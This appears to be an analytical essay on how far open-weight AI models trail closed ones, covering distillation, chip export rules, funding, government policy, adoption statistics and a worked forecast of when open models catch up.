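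Pilz and colleagues are less optimistic about followers catching up. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which gives each developer more performance for the same money. The best-funded developer reaches a new ability first. Smaller companies can afford it later, and eventually individuals can, but by then the leader has moved further ahead. The leader's advantage shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

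Both arguments make the outcome depend on whether better performance eventually stops making a model more useful, so they conflict less than they first appear to. A hospital that wants accurate summaries of its discharge letters needs only the access effect. A law firm whose opponents use the best available model may always benefit from a better one, because it needs to outperform them. Pilz and colleagues mention law and financial trading as fields where even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards.

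### Copying the leaders' methods

Cheaper training helps followers only if they know the better methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If closed developers keep the best algorithms secret, the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume for everyone will be smaller for followers. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that followers will still catch up on limited measures in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely.

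Secrecy has delayed copying but not prevented it. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek and others also followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible saves followers from spending money on ideas that might not work, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers.

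Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to work out a lot themselves. The leading developers can copy too, and open-weight developers such as DeepSeek make this easy by publishing their methods.

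### How much distillation matters

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly use it to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese developers' use of American models without permission. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. Moonshot AI had said in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

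Distillation can help, because the follower learns from the result of long trial and error that the closed developer has paid for. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. But gains on one test exaggerate the general benefit. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence across broader sets of tests, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

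In the earlier calculation, a threefold saving from distillation would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 3.3-fold and shorten the lag from ten and a half months to five and a half. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that the lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. But this agreement depends on taking "several-fold" to mean threefold. It could as easily mean fivefold, and losing a fivefold saving would more than triple the lag.

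Nathan Lambert took the opposite view in Interconnects in mid-2026, predicting that changes in distillation would not determine the balance between open and closed models. This prediction is now being tested. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, but warned that they might not work for long. The figure presumably covers only harvesting that Anthropic can detect. A person familiar with Moonshot AI's work also told Reuters that the company had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Models take months to train, so the lags that analysts measured up to December 2026 can reflect little of this change.

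### The November 2026 reports on chips

A second restriction on Chinese developers took effect on November 19. American export rules had long limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A US Commerce Department rule now requires data centres outside the United States to obtain a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

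A week later Reuters reported the likely consequences, citing people familiar with the companies, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. It said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which might delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until the middle of 2027.

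Longer intervals between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a leading open-weight model arrives every six months and trails by two months on release day, the lag averages five months. With a year between releases, it averages eight months and reaches 14 just before the next release. This assumes that nobody else takes the lead in the meantime. Companies can also shorten the lag by releasing improvements between flagships. Three days before the Reuters report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size.

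Some coverage that week warned of a nine-month lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) presented it as a possible result of chip controls and the distillation crackdown together. The figure comes from a report by The Information. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, a single source said that people inside DeepSeek had estimated the lag would grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. That estimate assumes a complete block, which had not happened, and apparently leaves out the chip rule. The combined effect could be larger, or much smaller if some distillation gets past the safeguards.

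The chip rule will affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot AI and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that also train on Chinese hardware do. Huawei's chips are the main substitute, but Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at up to 2 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) and Nvidia's Rubin at 50. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers.

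Existing overseas providers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, so Moonshot AI's worst case may not happen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the effects of blocked distillation and lost computing power should appear at different times. Blocking distillation affects the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller updates released between flagships, while losing computing power mainly affects the long first stage that each new flagship requires. A forecaster could therefore expect the smaller updates to weaken first. If they haven't weakened by the spring of 2027, the estimates of distillation's importance were probably too high.

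### Who pays for open weights

Even a developer with enough chips needs a reason to give its models away. In mid-2026 Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, because he thinks only revenue from AI attracts continued investment. He expected the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. If that trouble started in December 2026, releases would begin to suffer between March and September 2027. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House committee on China, reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing. That support could postpone the trouble for as long as the Chinese government considers the models worth the cost.

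Developers can also stay in business but stop releasing open weights. Alibaba, which built much of its reputation on open-weight models, offers the larger Qwen 4 only through its paid interface. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and release open versions "eventually". Baidu did the opposite and opened its models after DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI considers such decisions even harder to predict than the supply of computing power. When a leading open-weight developer releases a closed model instead, the open lag increases immediately, even though developers' ability to build good models hasn't changed.

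New American releases make the supply less dependent on China. In November 2026 the House committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Less than two weeks later, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. Amazon's announcement includes these scores, in percent:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed, older) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
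|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 61.2 |

Both open-weight models beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but fall far behind it on the other two tests. Amazon kept its private tasks out of Ergo's training, but it also chose those tasks, and they may resemble the work it built Ergo to do. Ergo still beats GPT-5.5, the best closed model in April, on all three tests. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, an American developer could plausibly take the lead in open-weight models, at least for programming.

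Small American models have caught up with Chinese ones too. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines, matched the older Qwen 3.8 27B. Nvidia announced its Nemotron 4 family in December, but nobody had yet compared it with the strongest open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*.

Amazon and Nvidia can benefit from open weights without selling access to a model, because people who run one need cloud services and chips. This may be a steadier motive than hoping to charge for the model later. Counterpoint's Wei Sun, cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, agrees that open models could bring such business but considers lasting revenue from them uncertain. Neither company needs its open model to match the best closed one, as long as customers who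 use it rent Amazon's servers or buy Nvidia's chips.

### Government policy

The American government supports open weights in general but worries about Chinese ones. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration would leave open models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI. A White House official reaffirmed its "strong support" in November, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* (The Straits Times). Practical help has been modest. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security omits open-weight AI.

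Officials have not restricted Chinese models. They have discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of these models, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The chairs of the two House committees want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American open-weight developers more computing power. The ban would reduce use of Chinese models without slowing their improvement. The extra computing power would speed up American releases.

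This position could change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that members of both parties are pressing for stricter controls on chip exports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models could help people create biological weapons, and a serious incident would strengthen the case for restricting them. Lambert thinks bans would fail in practice, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of people, and some other country would eventually train and publish one. He may be right, but a year's delay would make a forecast that assumed a four-month lag much too early.

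A decision by the Chinese government could have a faster effect. The House committee notes reports that the government has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. People could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the best new open models outside China would then have to come from American and European developers. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the firms that would save most by switching can be less free to use a model even when they can still download it.

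### Models the public can't use

Every published estimate of the lag is based on models that people can use, but closed developers may have stronger ones they haven't released. In 2026, for example, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in March and releases it in September, and an open-weight model matches it in December. The lag is then three months from the closed model's release but nine months from its completion.

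The public lag is the better guide for forecasting users' needs, because new demand begins only with the release in September, except among the few customers who get early access. A government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are needs the full lag.

Unreleased models can still affect later releases. Closed developers can use them to speed up their own research, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years. Other developers also can't distill models they have no access to. But if closed developers held back their best models for long enough, open-weight models would catch up with the best publicly available models without improving any faster. Some users would then get a new ability from an open-weight model first. According to the House committee, this has nearly happened in hacking, where an open-weight model from Zhipu built attacks comparable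 to Mythos Preview's about five months after Anthropic withheld it.

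## Whether sufficient performance leads to use

A firm can keep paying for a closed model long after an open-weight one could do the same work. Before it switches, someone at the firm has to hear about the alternative, test it, find a way to run it and decide that the saving is worth the effort. Publishing the weights makes switching easier, mainly because companies other than the developer can then sell the model, adapt it and build on it.

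### How published weights spread a capability

In 2025, 16companies offered DeepSeek V3 on the OpenRouter marketplace, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September of that year. The usage-weighted average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Companies that sold the same closed model usually charged the same price, as all five sellers of Claude Sonnet 4 did.

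Competition between hosts probably explains part of this difference, but the direct evidence is weak. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Small models are also cheap to run and may attract more hosts for that reason.

Better technology lowers prices too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available prices. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Among open models alone, it fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year, respectively.

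Gundlach and colleagues reason that companies hosting open models have little profit margin to cut, so falling prices for open models mostly reflect better hardware and algorithms. If prices across all models fall faster than that, competition is probably reducing margins on closed models. The difference between the two rates is small on the science questions and about 2.5-fold a year on the mathematics. But the 90% confidence intervals overlap widely (2.4 to 11.5 for all models on the science questions, 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones), so the data are compatible with competition having no effect.

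Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and tend to release a cheaper one instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the same week in autumn 2026, according to Infostart, a Hungarian news site summarising a Financial Times article. Releasing a cheaper model can keep customers, as TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* describes. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about half as much per token as its Fable 5. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from developers' applications to many companies' models. In August, nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 through the gateway reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

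The best models are becoming more expensive to use, even though users with fixed needs pay less every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models write out much longer reasoning.

Closed models can be cheaper than open-weight ones in the total cost of a job as well as in listed price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with the open-weight Kimi K3 and $640 with the closed Grok 4.5, which performed slightly worse.

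Firms can also run an open-weight model privately and adapt it. Infostart reports that the American telecommunications company AT&T fine-tunes open-weight models on its own data, and that they then match or outperform closed models on the relevant tasks. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built its internal chatbot on open-weight models and never lets customer data reach an outside closed model. Public usage figures exclude much of this work because it doesn't pass through a marketplace.

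Outsiders also publish their own versions. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face and mapped a family tree of about 685,000 with documented links to other models. Only about 61,000 of these were base models, which have no parent. The rest were mostly fine-tuned versions, compressed versions, or adapters, which are small add-on modules trained for a particular job. One connected group, which includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, contained 43.7% of the models. That share somewhat overstates the concentration, because a single model made by merging two others joins their families.

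Wei and colleagues also measured whether people build on a derivative or go back to its parent. For each derivative, they counted the models released in the next 90 days that built on it alone (X), on both it and its parent (Y), or on the parent alone (Z). They then calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

With three models in the first group, one in the second and two in the third, the result is 0.17, a slight shift towards the derivative. The average for 29,286 derivatives was −0.53, so people mostly went back to the parent. People thus seldom build on outsiders' improvements, and new capabilities spread mainly when one of a few developers releases a new base model. These counts measure what people build, which may differ from what they use, since a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a bank's production system.

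### How long use can trail sufficiency

Even a product that suits everyone spreads gradually. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of this process that forecasters still use. It assumes that people adopt a product either independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement or running their own test, or because others have adopted it. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, then

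dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. Imitation matters little at first, because there are few adopters to imitate. It then speeds adoption up until hardly anyone is left to adopt. Starting from zero, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38 a year, typical values for past consumer products, 10% of eventual adopters have the product after 2.3 years, half after 6.6 years and 90% after 11.8 years.

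Suppose that open-weight models become good enough for 80% of firms on a single day, and that all of those firms will eventually use them. At these rates, it would take 7.7 years for more than half of all firms to be using them. If both rates were five times as high, it would take about a year and a half. Firms can switch AI models far more easily than households can replace appliances, so the shorter delay is more plausible, but even a year and a half is several times the lag between closed and open-weight models.

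Some firms may never adopt an open-weight model, even if one is good enough for their needs. Taboga compares these models with open-source software, which began to spread in the early 1990s and was widely used commercially by the end of the decade. Open-source software appealed most to firms with their own engineers, very high volumes or a need to inspect and control the code. Many other firms kept buying finished products with support, and the two kinds of software still coexist.

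The Bass model is more useful for showing that a delay is likely than for predicting how long it will last. Early adoption grows at almost the same rate whether 30% or 90% of firms will eventually adopt, so that share is hard to estimate from the first few data points. The model also assumes that the product stays the same, but each better open-weight release can raise the share while firms are still responding to the last one. Most figures on AI use measure the amount of text rather than the number of adopters, which is what the model predicts.

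### What the adoption figures count

Vercel's gateway provides the most detailed series. The April to July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie, the September figures from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, and the December figure from Infostart.

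| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% |

A later Vercel report puts April at 13%, which makes little difference. The odds that a token went to an open-weight model grew by about 13% a month until April and by about 80% a month afterwards. Imitation at a steady rate wouldn't speed up growth so abruptly, so a new product is the likelier cause. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, when its models had under 1% of the gateway's tokens, and by July they were second only to Anthropic's. April is also the earlier of RedMonk's two dates for open-weight models becoming good enough. Use on this gateway may therefore have risen within months of the models becoming good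 enough, but DeepSeek's models were also very cheap, and the figures can't separate the effects of price and performance.

The shares of tokens and spending differ because closed models cost more. By the August figures, a closed token cost nearly eight times as much as an open-weight one. The average price of all tokens fell by 23.2% that month, but judging by the shares, the average closed token became about 5% more expensive. The overall price fell because open-weight tokens became cheaper and users moved towards them. On this gateway, at least, closed developers didn't respond to open-weight competition that month by charging less on average.

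Spending followed more slowly, and Anthropic still received 64% of it in August. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, Anthropic's share had fallen to about 32% in Vercel's November report. Open-weight models may not have taken all of the difference, since OpenAI's share was also higher than in December.

Closed models can lose share even as their use grows. According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. But total use grew nearly eightfold, so the number of tokens these models processed almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion. Their share fell because developers' use of open-weight models grew much faster.

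Business Standard, citing Mozilla's data, reports that the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026 were all open-weight, but that Google alone received 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together about another 20%. Shares of tokens and requests can differ because a coding agent may reread a whole project at every step, while a chatbot may get a single sentence. Business Standard says that open models do a disproportionate share of the work that uses many tokens.

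An invented example shows how all these figures can be true together. Ten firms each process 10 million tokens a month with closed models, at $8 per million. One of them then starts processing another 150 million tokens a month with an open-weight model, at $1 per million, without reducing its use of closed models. Open-weight models now account for 60% of tokens and 16% of spending, and 10% of the firms use them. If each open-weight request is an agent task that uses a million tokens, and each closed-model request is a chat that uses 10,000, open-weight models handle only 1.5% of requests.

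AT&T, which resembles the large user in this example, processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to Infostart. Open models handled 20% of its AI use by May 2026 and later 40%, according to *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. The company's data chief, Andy Markus, expected the share to reach perhaps 60% within months, and AT&T is aiming for 70% within a year.

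Markus also said AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. If every task had cost the same, moving 40% of the work to open models would save at most 40%, even if those models were free. AT&T may have moved its most expensive work first or found other savings, or the 80% may apply only to some tasks.

Surveys ask whether a firm uses a kind of model at all, so a firm that uses both open and closed models counts twice. If 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed models and 57% have adopted open ones, as Mozilla's survey seems to show, at least 30% have adopted both. But Business Standard also gives the same two percentages as the rates at which large firms get closed and open AI into production, so it may be describing one pair of results in two ways. If 57% is a success rate among firms that have tried open models, it doesn't show how many large firms use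 them.

Data on company spending suggest slower growth. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, told IT Brew that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, with spikes when a new Chinese model attracted attention. Token use could still be growing rapidly, because open-weight tokens are so cheap. Spending records may also miss some use, because a firm that runs DeepSeek's model on rented servers pays the cloud company rather than DeepSeek.

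None of these sources covers the whole market. Gateways attract developers who want to switch models easily, and their data omit firms that contract directly with developers of closed models. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounts for about 0.3% to 1% of the market.

### The puzzle of low use in 2025

Nagle and Yue asked why developers hadn't moved to open models sooner. In the summer of 2025, open models accounted for about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens and 4% of its revenue. They cost about a sixth as much as closed models and, weighted by use, scored 90% as high on GPQA.

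Nagle and Yue tested whether price and performance could explain the low use of open models by comparing 82 to 264 models, depending on which benchmarks they included. They estimated that an open model received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed model with the same price and benchmark scores. In versions of the analysis that allowed the effect of benchmark scores to differ between open and closed models, the estimates still showed lower use of open models but were no longer statistically significant.

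Some closed models were both worse on the tests and more expensive than an open alternative. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a programming test, and it cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that if everyone using such a closed model had switched to a better and cheaper open one, the average price would have fallen by about 70%. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

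This figure probably overstates what firms could have gained. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that it leaves out the cost of switching. The calculation also uses one benchmark at a time, so it can count an open model as a substitute for the Claude model a programmer uses because the open model answers more graduate science questions correctly. Part of the saving was also available without open models, because closed developers sell cheap models too. Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models had disappeared, their users could have moved to closed models that were at least as good for an extra $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion.

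Even the size of the puzzle is uncertain, since Demirer and colleagues found that open models had a 45% share on the same marketplace in August 2025. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that they also found this share rises and falls with the relative price and capability of open models, so developers evidently respond to both.

### Weighing the explanations

The Indian Express reports that open-weight models' share among OpenRouter's American users rose from 10% to 58% within about a year. Any explanation of their low use in 2025 therefore also has to allow for this rapid change.

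Switching costs weigh less on firms that use a lot of AI. Suppose that moving to a new model takes $10,000 worth of an engineer's time to rewrite prompts, reconnect tools and repeat tests. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, a firm that processes a billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month and recover the cost in about six months, by which time it might want to switch again. A firm with AT&T's volume would save over $73,000 a day at the same prices. Large users should therefore move first, and open models' share of tokens should rise long before most firms have switched. Taboga writes that one start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

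Hosting work explains much less of the low use of open models on OpenRouter, where other companies host them. It matters more to firms whose privacy rules exclude outside hosts. Mozilla's survey found that 51% of organisations adopting open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. AI projects of any kind reached production 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% of the time when firms built everything themselves. Firms that buy help may also have more money and simpler projects, so vendor help may not explain the whole difference.

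Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and distrust of China deters some buyers. Harman Kaur of Tanium, a cybersecurity company, told IT Brew that Chinese models tend to perform better but wasn't sure that Tanium should offer them to its customers. Australia and the Czech Republic have barred DeepSeek's products from government systems. Some of this worry comes from confusing a model with the service that hosts it. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't send its prompts to China, although it still has to consider flaws or biases in the weights. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear sees little risk of political bias in technical tasks such as choosing which tool to call.

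The growing use of open models among OpenRouter's American users suggests that distrust is not a general barrier, because many of the most popular open models on OpenRouter are Chinese. Banks and hospitals may be far more cautious than the developers who use OpenRouter. Taboga argues that the obstacle for such institutions is often the lack of a supplier that can accept legal liability.

Bundling probably matters most outside the marketplaces. People who subscribe to ChatGPT get search, file handling and a record of past conversations along with the model, and they can't keep the product and swap the model for Kimi K3. Coding agents have a similar advantage. Business Standard reports a case from Mozilla in which an outside company's software for running a model as an agent beat the model developer's own software by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the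 developer had tuned its software to its newest model and overtaken the best outside alternative. Someone who switches to an open-weight model may therefore lose more than the difference in benchmark scores.

Service quality differs too. In Taboga's comparison, Kimi K3 produced about 33 tokens a second and Fable 5 about 73. Moonshot AI also paused new subscriptions within days of K3's release because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Other hosts can relieve such a shortage once they have the weights, but only if they have enough chips for a model of that size.

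Benchmarks may also have overstated the abilities of open models. Their longer lag on private tests supports this, as does Mozilla's finding that closed models still lead on reasoning, long documents and complex agent tasks. In that case, some of the developers who stayed with closed models in 2025 were right to do so, and the later rise in open-model use partly reflects open models becoming good enough for agents. Nagle and Yue list this as one of several possible explanations but can't test it with their data.

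Inattention may also have delayed the change. Firms keep a familiar supplier because nobody is blamed for choosing it, and many had no reason to look for savings while they were still finding out what AI could do. Nowlan says SmartBear largely ignored costs for a year and a half and began testing open-weight models only once it had uses worth protecting. Smartsheet, another software company, told IT Brew it still favours speed over cost and expects to economise as its volume grows.

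Switching costs, inattention, and the better and cheaper models of 2026 fit the timing best on the marketplaces. Bundling is a stronger explanation for subscribers, as are liability and trust for regulated firms. We don't know how much each cause matters relative to the others, because no study has followed the same firms from testing a model to deciding whether to keep it.

### When use is evidence of sufficiency

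Of these explanations, only exaggerated benchmark scores and some of the differences in service imply that an unused open-weight model isn't good enough. A firm may ignore an adequate model for any of the other reasons. Low adoption therefore doesn't prove that open-weight models fall short of what users need.

Continued use is better evidence if the user could have chosen a closed model and has seen the results. AT&T meets both conditions. Open models were evidently good enough for about a fifth of its AI use by May 2026 and about two-fifths later, although some tasks required fine-tuning first. The rest of its work may require a closed model, or AT&T may not have moved it yet. Its target of 70% suggests that AT&T has yet to move at least some work that open models could do.

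Brief use is much weaker evidence, because a firm may only be trying a model out. Clubic reports that on Vercel's gateway, three in four teams that used a model at its peak had moved to another within a month. Most went to a newer version, so they weren't necessarily dissatisfied. But a burst of use after a release doesn't show that a model met anyone's needs for long.

Token counts can also exaggerate how much work a model does. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, roughly twice the median for other models. If open-weight models generally needed twice as many tokens per task, their 56% share of Vercel's tokens in August would correspond to only 39% of the tasks. Retries after failures add more tokens, so poor performance can raise a model's share.

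Adoption data are therefore most useful for setting the latest date by which open-weight models became good enough. If most members of a group have relied on these models for months while closed ones were available, the models were good enough for them by the time that use began, and possibly a year earlier. Vercel's figures don't yet provide such a date for most firms, because the tokens could come from a few large customers. A count of firms that have kept an open-weight model in production for six months, and of the tasks they use it for, would come much closer to providing one.

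## A worked forecast and how to test it

A forecast that starts in April 2026 can be checked against the releases that followed. On April 20, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Suppose GPT-5.5 was the first model good enough for some group of users, such as programmers who give an agent several hours of work at a time. The crossing date is when an open-weight model first matches GPT-5.5's score.

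### From scores to a date

The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data for its Capabilities Index. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance offered, April 20 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | Measured: Kimi K2.6's score |
| Performance demanded, April 20 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | GPT-5.5's score is measured, but the choice of GPT-5.5 is assumed |
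| Growth in performance offered | 14 points a year | Measured for the best models of any kind, assumed for open-weight ones |
| Growth in performance demanded | 0, 7 or 14 points a year | Assumed |

The index has no natural zero, so the forecaster divides the 7.7-point gap by the difference between the two growth rates instead of using the exponential formula. If demand stays flat, the wait is 7.7/14 = 0.55 years, or about six and a half months, and open-weight models reach the demanded level on November 6, 2026. If demand rises by 7 points a year, the wait doubles to 13 months. If it rises by 14 points a year, the gap stays at 7.7 points.

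In May, Epoch AI gave the same two models 151.6 and 158.2 points. Those scores would have put the first date almost four weeks earlier and the second about eight weeks earlier. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so the scores changed even though the models had not. A forecast should therefore state which version of the data it uses.

The growth rate is the weakest of the measured inputs because it describes the wrong group of models. A line fitted to the open-weight models that set records in Epoch AI's data, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K2.6, rises by only about 9 points a year. That slope is low partly because R1 was unusually strong for a starting point, and adding DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month earlier, raises it to 11. A forecaster in April 2026 therefore had better reasons to expect 9 to 11 points a year than 14.

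| Growth in demand, points a year | Crossing if open models gain 14 a year | Crossing if they gain 9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| 7 | May 2027 | February 2030 |
| 14 | Never | Never |

The lag offers a rough check on these dates. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Counting from GPT-5.5's release, the average lag gives late November 2026, the shortest gives late August 2026 and the longest gives late June 2027. The average supports the November date because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, though some Chinese models are closed.

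### What happened next

In mid-July the forecast looked too optimistic because the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 152.0 points, more than two below the line that rises by 14 points a year. Then Kimi K3 was released with 157.3 points, almost three above the line.

Kimi K3 still scored 1.3 points below GPT-5.5, but the uncertainty in both scores is larger than that gap. If the errors are independent, Kimi K3 has roughly a one-in-four chance of being the better model. It would therefore probably count as having caught up under the 5% rule that Epoch AI used in May to measure the lag, and the crossing would fall in July. A forecaster who requires a higher score than GPT-5.5's would have to wait for another model.

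Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, was probably that model. It was too late for Epoch AI's September data, but it beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests in Amazon's comparison. It also passed Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI rates almost four points above GPT-5.5, on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The forecast date of November 6 was therefore very close, but partly by luck, because the calculation assumed steady growth and open-weight models advanced in large jumps.

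It is unclear whether Kimi K3 marked a faster trend, because one strong release isn't enough evidence. Including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 raises the slope for open-weight models from 9 points a year to about 10. thezvi noted that a preliminary, unofficial score put Kimi K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, which would make it less of a surprise. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitted lines to comparisons between individual models, but warns that they hide changes in trend and could disadvantage Kimi K3.

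### Which input moves the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values that gave November 2026.

| Input changed | Values tried | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6's score | 152.6 to 149.4 | September to December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5's score | 156.4 to 161.5 | September 2026 to January 2027 |
| Growth in performance offered | 19 to 9 points a year | September 2026 to February 2027 |
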